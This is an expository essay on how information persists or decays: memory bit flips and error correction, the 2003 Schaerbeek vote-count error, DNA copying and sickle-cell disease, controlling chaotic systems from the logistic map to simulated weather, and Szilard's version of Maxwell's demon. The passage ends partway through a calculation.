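Flash memory, the kind in phones and memory cards, keeps bits without power by trapping electrons inside a transistor. Trapping more electrons raises the voltage needed to switch the transistor on, according to *STAR* (2025). To read a cell, the chip applies a reference voltage to its gate, and the cell's state determines how much current flows, as in *NITRO* (2026). The trapped electrons therefore store the data and also act as the input to an amplifier. Storing more bits in each cell leaves less room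 for error, because the levels are closer together. A cell that stores four bits needs 16 levels. If those levels span 6 volts and the cell's capacitance is 20 attofarads, the full range takes about 750 electrons, and neighbouring levels differ by only about 50.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Restoration can itself fail. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the consequences in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956. One example is a memory element that repeats its own state at every step and gets it wrong with probability ε. If ρₛ is the chance that it is still right after s steps, then

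ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½).

The same arithmetic applied to the bad phone line. With an average of one error per million steps, the element is right only 57 per cent of the time after a million steps.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the element that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

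ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1 per cent and the copies are wrong 5 per cent of the time, one vote reduces the error to 1.7 per cent, and further rounds bring it close to 1.03 per cent, where it stays. If ε is a sixth or more, the error drifts up to 50 per cent despite the voting. Even with a good voting element, the result can be no more reliable than the last part that handles it.

To get past that limit, von Neumann sent each message along a bundle of many lines. At least 93 per cent of the lines must be active for a "yes" and at most 7 per cent for a "no", and anything in between is a malfunction. Each logical operation tends to add up the errors in its inputs, so he followed it with a "restoring organ", a network that pushes the bundle back towards having all or none of its lines active. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 2.7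 per cent of steps, and a bundle of 20,000 lines in about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per step. Suppose each bundle held a bit and restored it every 64 milliseconds, and that each malfunction flipped the bit. The smaller bundle would lose most of its reliability in about a second, and the larger one in over three billion years.

Even in such a machine, the information is not strictly permanent, because a finite bundle always has some chance of failing. Gács (1986), who built on von Neumann's work, wrote that stored information is "subject to decay and therefore must be actively maintained".

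Von Neumann thought bundles of 20,000 lines impractical with the technology of the time, though perhaps not for nerves. A memory cell gets a similar benefit with less hardware, because its 70,000 electrons together represent one bit and a few hundred can go astray without changing it. Von Neumann also pointed out that a restoring device needs at least two levels to which it can restore signals. A device that pushed every signal to the same level would preserve no information.

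### The 4,096 extra votes

On the night of Belgium's federal election of 18 May 2003, one candidate in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, had more preference votes than the candidate's entire list had received votes. The best evidence of what happened is *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003) by the Collège d'experts, the panel Belgium had appointed to check its electronic voting.

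Investigators traced the error to one polling station. Its voters had used magnetic cards, which were still in the ballot box, so officials could recount them. The recount gave the candidate 4,096 fewer votes. This is 2¹², the value of the thirteenth binary digit of a counter, so a single change from 0 to 1 in that digit would explain the whole error.

The panel found no fault in the station's computer and could not reproduce the error in two days of tests. It then reviewed the program, which set its vote counters to zero at the start, kept a copy of each card in memory during the day, and added the votes to the counters when the station closed. Nothing in the code could account for the extra votes, and the code had no second count or cross-check that would have caught them. The panel concluded that the cause was "very probably" a spontaneous, random change of one bit between the program's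 start and the closing of the station.

The evidence for a flipped bit is fairly strong. Only 13 of the whole numbers from 1 to 8,191 are powers of two, so an error of random size in that range would be a power of two about once in 630 times. A bug can also produce a power of two, but the panel looked for a bug and did not find one.

The case for a cosmic ray is much weaker, and the panel never mentions one in its discussion of the incident. Mail & Guardian's *Cosmic rays could mean fried chips* (2007) presented it as the cause, and also wrongly described the extra votes as extra voters. Gizmodo was more careful, writing in its report on a talk by the engineer Bharat Bhuva that a cosmic ray "could have caused" the error. Bhuva told Gizmodo that blaming such an event often means ruling out everything else first.

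Cosmic rays can flip a stored bit. When they hit the upper atmosphere, they produce showers of neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron that strikes a silicon nucleus in a chip can produce fast charged particles. A particle that deposits a million electronvolts in silicon frees about 280,000 electrons. That is about eight times the difference between a full charge and the midpoint in the cell described above, so a fraction of them would be enough to flip the bit. But radioactive traces in a chip's packaging can also flip a bit, as can a weak memory cell that fails only once. The flipped bit is identical in each case, and the panel ran its tests days later.

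If a cosmic ray was responsible, one neutron changed an official count by a large amount, but nobody could learn anything about the neutron from the error. Like a detector, the counter had a threshold and a power supply, but it had no shielding to block all but one chosen kind of particle. The returning officers could tell that the count was wrong only because it was impossibly large. If the lowest binary digit had flipped instead, the count would have risen by a single vote, and probably no one would have noticed.

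Error-correcting memory is designed for this kind of event. It stores a few check bits alongside the data, each recording whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the simplest version, which Richard Hamming invented at Bell Labs, the bits are numbered 1 to 7, and bits 1, 2 and 4 are the check bits. The first check covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If bit 6 flips, the second and third checks fail and the first passes. The numbers of the failed check bits, 2 and 4, add up to 6, the number of the faulty bit, so the memory flips that bit back.

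Server memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two. In Schaerbeek, it would have corrected the counter the next time the computer read it, if the flip happened in the memory chips rather than the processor.

### Copies of copies

The recount in Schaerbeek worked because the votes existed in two places. One reader of Wentworth's argument about the game of telephone objected that people recover lost information all the time, for example by asking a week later about a remark they didn't catch. The inequality behind the argument still holds, because a layer includes everything that separates the source from what comes later. That covers the speaker's memory in the reader's example and the box of magnetic cards in Schaerbeek. Both examples show that information can last in things that don't change and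 in extra copies.

The two together can carry information much further. In the earlier chain of phone calls, the tenth person had almost no information about the coin toss. Suppose each caller says the result eleven times over the same bad line, with independent errors, and each listener passes on whichever face they heard more often. The error rate per call falls from one in ten to about three in ten thousand, and the tenth person has 0.97 bits. Modern long-distance links depend on the same combination. They send extra symbols for error correction, and equipment along the way restores the signal.

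Wentworth gives an example in which copying works even without restoration. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. Each copy has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The person repeats this with each new piece, so after n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings.

The errors from the first round never go away, but there are two of them, and their average has variance σ²/2. The second round adds four independent errors, whose average has variance σ²/4, and the third adds σ²/8. After n rounds the average length of all the strings differs from the original by a random error with variance

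σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ).

The standard deviation therefore approaches σ, the size of a single copying error, and never exceeds it. If σ is 1 cm, the standard deviation is 0.71 cm after one round, 0.87 cm after two and 0.9995 cm after ten.

After 100 rounds, a single string has gone through 100 copying errors in a row, which add up to about 10 cm. If the lengths of the original strings also typically vary by 10 cm, and both lengths and errors follow bell curves, that string gives only half a bit of information about the original, while the average of all the strings still gives 3.3 bits. The average is the deterministic constraint that the Telephone Theorem requires, although it becomes exact only in the limit of many rounds. It changes less with each round, and by the twentieth the change is about a hundredth of a millimetre.

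The drawback is the number of strings, which is over a billion for thirty rounds and would be about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A refreshed memory cell doesn't need more copies for each additional round, because restoration removes each round's errors before the next begins. However, the cell can store only one of a set of fixed values, whereas the strings can preserve any length.

### Genes as stored detail

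One commenter objected to Wentworth's use of chaos to explain why so few quantities matter at a distance. The commenter wrote that people carry genes, which can have almost arbitrary effects, and that noise does not wipe these effects away because the body copies genes digitally. Wentworth replied that genes are perfectly valid abstractions. A summary can describe a small part of a system, as a gene does, rather than the whole, as temperature does.

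The digital part of the comparison is quite exact. DNA has four letters, and the cell's copying machinery matches each letter to its partner and repairs most mismatches. A slightly bent or jostled letter still gets its ordinary partner, just as a slightly high voltage still gives a clean output. From parent to child, roughly one letter in 80 million changes in human DNA.

Sickle-cell disease shows that a change to one letter of DNA can affect the whole body. The gene for one of the two kinds of protein chain in haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, normally contains the letters GAG at one point. In people with the disease, those letters are GTG. According to *Sickle Cell Anemia and Inflammation*, the change from A to T replaces one building block of the chain, glutamic acid, with another, valine. The part of the letter that differs has only about 15 atoms.

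*Genetic Determinants of Wound Healing* describes the effects of the valine, which creates a water-repelling patch on the protein's surface. When the haemoglobin releases its oxygen, these patches stick together, and the molecules join into long, stiff fibres that bend the red cell into a sickle shape. The rigid cells burst easily and block small blood vessels. A red cell contains about 270 million haemoglobin molecules, all built from the same instructions, and the body's metabolism supplies the energy to build them.

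The letter is also a channel, because people can infer it from its effects. In 1949 Linus Pauling's team found that haemoglobin from sickle-cell patients moved differently from normal haemoglobin in an electric field, and a few years later Vernon Ingram traced the disease to a single amino-acid change.

The sickle-cell mutation has also lasted for thousands of years. The DNA around the altered letter comes in several patterns, which researchers once took as evidence that the mutation had arisen independently several times. Esoh and Wonkam (2021), in *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation*, consider a single African origin confirmed. Whole-genome sequencing dates that origin to 259 generations ago, or about 7,300 years, according to *Sickle Cell Disease in Children and Adolescents*, though *Genetic comparison of sickle cell anaemia cohorts* also cites an estimate of 22,000 years. At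 the usual mutation rate, the chance that a given letter changes over 259 generations in one line of descent is about 1 in 300,000.

The altered letter has lasted because cells copy it as faithfully as they copied the original, and malaria has made it common. People with one altered copy of the gene have some protection against severe malaria, so they left more descendants in regions with the disease. About 5.5 million babies a year are now born with one altered copy. If the single-origin account is right, all of those copies descend from a change in a single DNA molecule. Whatever caused that change, perhaps a copying error or chemical damage, left no more trace than whatever flipped the bit in Schaerbeek.

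Wentworth's reply suits this case well. The altered letter is present in nearly every nucleated cell of a carrier, so two doctors who test different cells will agree about it, much as two people looking at different parts of a turning gear will agree about its speed. It also predicts things far from those cells, such as whether a child may inherit the disease. The commenter's point still makes one part of the theory harder to defend. Three quantities are enough to describe a box of gas, but a human genome has about three billion letters. The theory needs some limit on how many such details the world can hold for its summaries to stay small.

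## Steering a chaotic system with small pushes

A memory cell keeps one difference and discards the rest, whereas a chaotic system, such as the row of billiard balls, amplifies every difference. Nobody can therefore predict a chaotic system's state far ahead or trace it back to a particular cause. Someone who keeps measuring and correcting the system can still steer it, sometimes with very weak pushes.

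### How fast an error grows

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x → r·x(1 − x)

Ecologists use the logistic map as a crude model of an animal population, where x is this year's population on a scale from 0 to 1 and r is the growth rate. A small population grows, and one close to 1 crashes from overcrowding. If r = 4 and x starts at 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088, and the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern.

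Suppose two copies of the system start 10⁻¹² apart. Each step multiplies the gap by the slope of the map at the current value, 4(1 − 2x), whose size ranges from 0 in the middle to 4 at either end. Over many steps, the gap doubles per step on average. It is about a billionth after ten steps, a millionth after twenty and a thousandth after thirty. After about forty it is as large as the whole range, and the two copies are no more alike than two unrelated runs.

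The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a very small error grows. For a rule like this one, it is the average of the logarithms of the slopes s₁, s₂ and so on that the system meets along its path:

λ = (1/n)(ln|s₁| + ln|s₂| + … + ln|sₙ|), for large n.

If the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive, an initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀e^(λn) over n steps until it is about as large as the system's range. In a bounded system, a positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. For the logistic map at r = 4, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

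A change of variable shows where the doubling comes from. If x = sin²(πθ), the next value is 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ), which equals sin²(2πθ). Each step therefore doubles θ, and only the fractional part of θ affects x. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the first digit after the point no longer matters. After forty steps, x depends only on the digits of the original θ from the forty-first onwards.

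A forecaster who can accept an error of Δ can see ahead

n = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

steps. To forecast x to within 0.1 at r = 4, the forecaster must know the starting value to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ for forty steps and 8 × 10⁻²⁶ for eighty. Every ten extra steps take three more decimal places, so an instrument a thousand times better adds only ten steps to the forecast.

Working backwards is just as hard. Every value except the maximum has two possible predecessors, x and 1 − x, so a value at step forty has about a trillion possible starting points, spread over the whole range. Someone who sees only step forty therefore learns practically nothing about the twelfth decimal place of the start, even though that digit has a decisive influence on step forty. Aiming the system by choosing its start would require setting the start to thirteen or fourteen decimal places.

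### Holding an unstable point

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, found a way to control chaotic systems without such precision. Their method is usually called OGY, after their initials. A chaotic system contains infinitely many motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These motions are unstable, so the system never stays on one, but it keeps passing close to them. The controller picks one, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes small corrections to keep it there.

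*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000), a long review of the field, explains the method on the logistic map at r = 3.8. The simplest repeating motion is a fixed point, a value the map leaves unchanged. Solving x = 3.8x(1 − x) gives 1 − 1/3.8, or 0.7368. The map's slope there is −1.8, so a small deviation changes sign and grows 1.8-fold at every step. Without control, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 0.1 after eight steps.

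The controller then does nothing until the system comes close to the fixed point. At r = 3.8 the system wanders between about 0.18 and 0.95. If it visited all of that range equally often, it would come within 0.001 of the fixed point about once in 385 steps.

Suppose the system then arrives at 0.7378, which is 0.001 too high. Without help, the next value would be about 0.0018 too low. Raising r by a small amount Δr raises the next value by x(1 − x)Δr, which is 0.194Δr near the fixed point. The controller needs these two effects to cancel:

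0.194Δr = 1.8 × 0.001, so Δr ≈ 0.0093.

For one step, the controller uses r = 3.8093, a change of about 0.25%. The next value is 0.736834, which is 8 millionths below the target. The controller returns r to 3.8, measures again and calculates a new nudge, which is more than a hundred times smaller. In a system without noise, the nudges would shrink almost to zero.

The method works because the system is chaotic. At r = 2.8 the logistic map is not chaotic and settles at 0.6429, and permanently raising r by 0.0093 only moves that value to 0.6440. At r = 3.8, temporary changes no larger than this can hold the system at the fixed point or keep it alternating between 0.3737 and 0.8894, another of its unstable motions. To switch from one to the other, the controller stops pushing, lets the system wander, and starts again when it passes near the new target. Ott and colleagues suggested that designers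 might deliberately build chaos into a device that had to do several jobs, and speculated that brains might need chaos for the same reason.

With more than one variable, a typical target attracts the system along some directions and repels it along others. The controller only has to push the system onto an attracting direction, and the system's own motion then carries it toward the target. The controller does not need the equations. It can record one measurable quantity, look for moments when the system almost repeats itself, and use them to estimate the position of the target and the growth rates.

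Weaker pushes mean longer waits, because the system must come closer to the target before the pushes are strong enough to steer it. For the logistic map, a push ten times smaller means a wait about ten times longer. Ott and colleagues tested their formula for the waiting time on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic rule with two variables. For the version they used, the formula implies that a push ten times smaller makes the wait about fifteen times as long. They used 128 random starting points for each size of push, and the results followed the predicted trend with a good deal of scatter.

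### What the controller has to know

If a controller's measurement is wrong by m, its correction leaves the system off target by 1.8m at the next step. If the largest nudge allowed is 0.0093, the controller can correct deviations of up to about 0.001, so measurements need to be accurate to about 0.00035. The required accuracy stays the same however long the control lasts. Keeping the system on target for 1,000 steps by setting it precisely once at the start would instead take about 255 extra decimal places, because 1.8¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10²⁵⁵.

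The two methods use about the same amount of information. Control theorists have proved that no controller can hold a system at a point like this without receiving at least about 0.85 bits (log₂ 1.8) about the system per step. Over 1,000 steps, that is about 848 bits, or 255 decimal digits. The controller receives this information gradually, as each digit grows large enough to measure.

Noise also limits control, because when control is working, the deviation at each step is mostly the noise added in the last step. If that noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0002, it pushes the system outside the controllable range of 0.001 about once in 1.7 million steps. With a standard deviation of 0.0005, it does so about once in 22 steps. The controller must then wait for the system to come back. When Ott and colleagues added noise to the Hénon map, the system stayed near the fixed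 point except for occasional bursts of chaos, which became rarer as the noise fell.

The controller also fails if it waits too long between measurements. If it measures the logistic map only every tenth step, noise of 0.0002 per step grows to about 0.048 between measurements, nearly fifty times what it can correct. Ritz et al. (1997), in *Chaos Control with Adjustable Control Times*, controlled very unstable motions by correcting more often in each cycle. Some systems move so fast that measuring and calculating take too long. For such systems, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, calculated each push one or more cycles ahead. In the logistic example, each step of advance planning would multiply the effect of a measurement error by 1.8.

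### A ribbon, a heart and a message

The first laboratory test came within months of the theory. In 1990 Ditto, Rauseo and Spano took a ribbon of magnetoelastic metal, which becomes stiffer or softer in a magnetic field, and drove it with an oscillating field until it moved chaotically. They had no equations for the ribbon, so they worked from its recorded motion. With small changes to the field, they could hold the ribbon in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles, and switch between the two at will.

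Experimenters went on to control chaotic lasers, electronic circuits and chemical reactions, and Boccaletti and colleagues also list work on a rabbit's heart and a slice of brain tissue. Spano, one of the ribbon experimenters, and Ott described the idea as a paradox in *Controlling Chaos* (1995), because the sensitivity that rules out long-range prediction also allows control by "tiny perturbations".

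Control also lets people send information through a chaotic system. Anyone who watches the ribbon can see which motion the experimenters chose, even though they changed the field only slightly. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a more practical version that uses a simple electrical oscillator. Without control, the oscillator produces positive and negative voltage peaks in a seemingly random order that carries no message. If a positive peak stands for 1 and a negative peak for 0, small current pulses can steer the oscillator to produce a chosen message.

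How much a receiver can learn in this way depends on the sender's precision. In the logistic map at r = 4, the current value of θ already contains the digits that will matter thirty steps later. A sender who could set θ to thirty binary places could write a 30-bit message into it all at once, and a receiver watching each step could read it. Noise that disturbs θ by about a millionth spoils everything after the first twenty or so binary digits, so the sender has to add the rest of the message later.

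### Reaching a distant state

With OGY, the controller waits for the system to reach the target on its own, which can take a long time. Targeting shortens the wait by using small pushes to bring the system there. For example, in the logistic map at r = 4, a controller might want to move the system from 0.3 to 0.9 in twenty steps. Shifting the starting θ by at most 2⁻²¹, which changes x by less than 1.4 millionths, is enough to reach any value. To land within 0.001 of the target, however, the controller must know and set the starting value to within about a billionth.

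In practice, a controller can aim roughly at first and correct along the way. At r = 3.8, where small errors grow by about half at each step, nudges of up to 0.0093 can bring the system anywhere in the region in about a dozen steps. The controller picks the nudge that leads to the fixed point and then starts the OGY corrections, instead of waiting about 385 steps for the system to come near that point by itself.

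Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) developed a simple procedure for steering systems that a one-variable map approximately describes, and showed that it works even with noise. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first experimental test in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*. They could quickly steer a real chaotic system from an arbitrary starting state to any state it could reach.

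Spacecraft navigators had already used the same idea on a much larger scale. NASA launched ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun. When that mission ended, the spacecraft still had about 68 kg of its original 91 kg of hydrazine fuel, according to Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015). It weighed about 480 kg at launch, so burning all the remaining fuel would have changed its speed by roughly 350 metres per second, about a third of the Moon's speed around the Earth. A team under Robert Farquhar of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center planned a route to a comet that used the Moon's gravity instead.

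ISEE-3 left its station on 10 June 1982. Over the next eighteen months, fifteen engine burns and five passes by the Moon sent it out of the Earth–Moon system. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet when it flew past Giacobini–Zinner. The Moon's motion supplied energy that the fuel could not. Navigators also planned burns for the points closest to the Earth (*Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape*, 1984), because a burn changes an orbit's energy most where the spacecraft moves fastest.

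The last lunar pass was about 120 km above the surface, and a small change in the approach to such a close pass greatly changes the path afterwards. If the spacecraft was moving at 1 km per second relative to the Moon, a sideways push of 1 cm per second 28 hours beforehand would have shifted its path by about a kilometre. The Moon's gravity would have turned that shift into a change of about 20 cm per second in its departure velocity, about twenty times the push. By the time of the comet encounter, the difference would have grown to nearly 12,000 km. Tracking errors were 0.3 to 2 cm per second, about the size of this push. As with the logistic map, the navigators could use this sensitivity only by measuring again and correcting.

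Thruster burns in 1986 aimed the spacecraft at another pass by the Moon 28 years later, on 10 August 2014. eoPortal's *ISEE-3* says this pass was meant to bring it back into orbit around the Earth. In May 2014 NASA signed an agreement letting a publicly funded team of volunteers take over the spacecraft. They made contact, but its propulsion system failed that July. Without further corrections, it passed the Moon and continued around the Sun.

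### Steering simulated weather

The atmosphere is chaotic, and Takemasa Miyoshi, a meteorologist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, wants to control it with methods from weather forecasting. Forecasters correct a simulation with observations to keep it close to the real weather, a process called data assimilation. In *Taming the Butterfly*, Miyoshi (2026) describes control as the reverse process, in which the controller pushes the real weather to keep it close to a simulation of the weather people want.

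Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried the idea on the model in which Edward Lorenz discovered chaos in the 1960s. The model has three variables, x, y and z, and its path traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings. It circles one wing for a while, then switches unpredictably to the other. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it in one wing.

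One run of the model served as "nature". The controller received only noisy readings of it, once every eight steps. From these it made three slightly different forecasts, each covering about four circuits of a wing. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller compared it with one that did not and used the difference to choose the direction of its pushes. It then pushed nature at each of the next seven steps.

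With pushes of size 0.05, the controller kept the system in one wing for all 8,000 steps of the example run, or about 106 circuits. The pushes were much smaller than both the typical error in the readings (1.4) and the error in the controller's estimate of the state (0.32). Random pushes of this size were ineffective. Direction mattered more than size, and comparing two forecasts that start almost together but end in different wings shows which direction to use. Forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits rarely gave enough warning.

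Miyoshi and Sun describe their most effective pushes as less than 3 per cent of the observation error. They look larger compared with the system's own motion. A push of 0.05 is about 9 per cent of the distance the controlled system moved in one step, and the controller gave many of them. When the pushes were small, most did not prevent a switch by themselves, but control was much less successful when those were left out, so the small pushes had to accumulate.

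In this model, pushing only z is enough to control the whole system, but observing only z is not enough to track it, as Miyoshi (2026) points out in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*. One reason is that the equations are symmetrical. Reversing the signs of x and y turns a path in one wing into a path in the other without changing z, so someone who sees only z cannot tell the wings apart.

Miyoshi's group and others have since tried this kind of control on other toy models. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a system the controller could only partly observe. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Controlling eddies in the non-autonomous Lorenz-84 Model*, added changing seasons to another simple atmospheric model and tried to steer it away from dangerous patterns, an approach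 they call "Weather Jiu-Jitsu". In models with so few variables, a controller can push a large part of the system at once, which nobody can do to the atmosphere.

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, simulating a tropical cyclone on a 2,000 km square with grid points 5 km apart. As before, the controller could not see the "natural" storm directly, and it made 100 forecasts, each an hour ahead. Each hour for three days, it could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the storm's centre. It aimed to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

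Every version of the method except the most restricted weakened the storm. The best places to act were about 250 km from the centre, where drier air reduced cloud formation and heat release around the eye. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 km², whereas earlier work on weakening storms by cooling the sea had suggested treating around 100,000 km².

This is still a very large push. The controller removed about 0.5 grams of vapour per kilogram of air from a layer 500 metres deep, which over 1,000 km² is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water in a single intervention. Sawada and colleagues compare it to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent. Chemical films on water can cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work under a cyclone or what else they would do to the sea, and the treated area would have to move with the storm.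 The simulated controller also had hourly readings of wind, humidity and temperature at every second grid point, far more than forecasters have for a real cyclone. Sawada and colleagues say they are not proposing a workable method.

Pushes that are too strong can break a simulation. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) describes a search for ways to reduce rainfall in a simulation based on real atmospheric conditions. Pushes to a single grid cell, kept within limits taken from a simpler test, sometimes made the simulated weather physically inconsistent and stopped the run.

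AI weather models make the search for useful pushes much quicker. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast, a model that learned to forecast from past weather records. They took all 219 extreme rainfall cases in 2022 that passed a set threshold and made small changes to temperature and wind twelve hours before the forecast rain. Forecast rainfall in the target area fell by an average of 31 per cent with the gentlest changes and up to 85 per cent with the strongest. Of the grid points that had been above the extreme threshold, 78 per cent fell below it at the gentlest setting and all fell below it at the two strongest.

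Some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, so a real intervention might shift a flood as well as reduce one. Ueyama and colleagues took this as a sign that the results were physically reasonable. For comparison, they ran an existing method designed to fool forecasting models. It removed 95 per cent of the rain, in some cases without any increase nearby. A search for small pushes can thus exploit a flaw in the model and find a push that may not work in the real atmosphere.

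Their own changes also reduced rainfall in a second AI model, GraphCast, in the examples from India and Brazil, and partly reduced it in one from Japan. They have not tested these changes in a physics-based simulation, where pushes that do not fit the balance of forces in the air may quickly die away. Testing that matters more than getting a larger reduction in an AI model.

### Errors from outside

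Even if engineers could build the equipment, they could control only a small part of the atmosphere. Forecasters keep a simulated atmosphere in step with the real one by making large corrections all over the globe, but making equally widespread changes to the real atmosphere is impossible. In *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, Sawada (2026) therefore asks how long a controller can keep one region close to a chosen path while the weather outside it evolves freely, and works out what happens at the region's edges.

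Call the initial difference between the actual and chosen weather Eᵢₙ inside the region and Eₒᵤₜ outside it. If the controller suppresses differences inside the region at a high rate γ, it can keep them below their starting size for about

T = (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)Eᵢₙ / (bEₒᵤₜ)]

where λ is the rate at which errors grow outside and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. The formula has the same form as the one for the forecast horizon, and stronger equipment gives similarly small returns. If outside errors double every twelve hours, a controller with twice the suppression rate gains at most about twelve more hours. A thousandfold increase gains at most about five days.

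Sawada tested this on a standard chaotic equation in two dimensions, with a target region covering 0.4 per cent of the area. Strong enough control devices spread over the whole area shrank the difference from the chosen path and kept it small. When the same devices were only inside the target region, the difference shrank briefly, then grew quickly as errors came in from outside. Across 100 pairs of starting conditions, identical devices held the region for very different lengths of time. They worked better when the chosen path differed from the natural one mainly inside the region.

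The formula approximates small errors as growing at a steady rate, and it did not predict each case exactly. But it suggests that a controller should aim for slightly different weather in one small region, and choose a new target as the old one becomes unreachable. The region's boundary is a layer in Wentworth's sense, so a controller who measures only inside the region cannot correct an error from outside until the error has crossed the boundary.

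People tried to weaken real storms long before these simulations. On 16 September 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide, which encourages water droplets to freeze, into the clouds around the eye of Hurricane Esther. A second aircraft then measured weaker winds nearby. The US project that followed, Stormfury, ran for about two decades without establishing that seeding had a reliable effect. Researchers can rerun a simulated storm without the push and compare the two, but a real storm happens only once and changes strength on its own, so even a push that worked would be hard to distinguish from natural variation. Japan now has a national research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

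## A gas handled by an agent that can track its molecules

Pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict nearly everything that ordinary instruments will later measure about a sealed box of gas, but they seem much less useful for locating one particular molecule. In a conversation he published in 2024, the AI alignment researcher Martín Soto suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful concept because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

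### Predicting one molecule

Wentworth replied that the usual three quantities are the right summary even for that person, if the task is to predict the particle's later position from earlier data on the same gas. Soto objected that knowing the pressure does not help to find the particle, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the box at any given pressure.

Someone who knows that a molecule is in a sealed one-litre box, and not loose in a room of 50 cubic metres, has about 16 bits of information about its position, all of it from the volume. Pressure, temperature and other readings from ordinary instruments add nothing to this. The best available forecast is that the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box.

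Even the volume doesn't help with some questions. Wentworth's example is the tenth binary digit of the particle's position. In a box 10 cm across, that digit shows whether the particle is in an odd or an even slice out of 1,024, each about a tenth of a millimetre thick. The earlier data give no better than even odds of guessing the digit, so someone who only wants to answer this question needs no concepts for the gas.

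More precise data would help only briefly, because in ordinary air each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's direction roughly 180-fold. An observer who knew every molecule's direction to a billionth of a radian would lose track of their paths after about four collisions, in less than a billionth of a second. Rough knowledge of where a molecule is lasts longer, because collisions keep it from getting far. In still air it drifts about 6 mm in the first second, and only after a few minutes is it equally likely to be anywhere in the box. Wentworth's claim therefore applies to times that are not too close together.

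Soto and Wentworth eventually agreed that the summary depends on the observer. An observer's senses and instruments determine which states of the gas it can tell apart, and it can choose only which of those distinctions to ignore. Wentworth still expects capable agents to converge on similar concepts, because they can build whatever instruments they need.

An agent with instruments that can follow single molecules can keep measuring them and act on each reading before it goes out of date, as controllers of chaotic systems do. It therefore doesn't have to forecast from one perfect snapshot.

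### Maxwell's demon

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described such an agent in an 1867 letter to Peter Guthrie Tait. A partition with a small trapdoor divides a box of gas, and a tiny being watches the molecules approach. It lets fast molecules through to one side and slow ones to the other. One side heats up and the other cools, although the being has done no work on the gas, and an engine could run on the temperature difference.

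This appears to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall. The entropy of a gas measures how many microscopic arrangements fit its large-scale description. The law implies that no engine can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work with no other effect.

In 1929 Leo Szilard simplified Maxwell's demon to an agent and a box that contains a single molecule and whose walls stay at temperature T. The agent slides a thin wall into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side, and checks which side it is on. The agent then attaches a weight to the wall so that the molecule's impacts lift the weight as they push the wall towards the empty side. When the wall reaches the end of the box, the agent removes it and starts again.

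The gas law gives the work. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the wall moves slowly, the molecule regains from the warm box the energy it passes to the weight, so the temperature stays the same. As the space open to the molecule grows from half the box, V/2, to the whole box, V, the work is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2.

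At 300 K, about room temperature, this energy is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It comes from heat in the surroundings. The agent needs the reading to know which way the wall will move.

An unreliable reading is worth less. As *A Demon that remembers* (2026) points out, an agent with wrong information does worse than gain nothing, because the engine then does negative work. Suppose the detector gives the wrong side one time in ten, like the bad phone line. If the agent let the wall run to the end of the box, then one time in ten it would be trying to squeeze the molecule into no space at all. Its best plan is to stop the wall when the side it believes to be empty still has a tenth of the volume. If the reading was right, the molecule has expanded from half the box to nine tenths, which yields kT ln 1.8, or 0.59 kT. If it was wrong, the agent has squeezed the molecule from half the box into a tenth,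 which costs kT ln 5, or 1.61 kT. The average gain is

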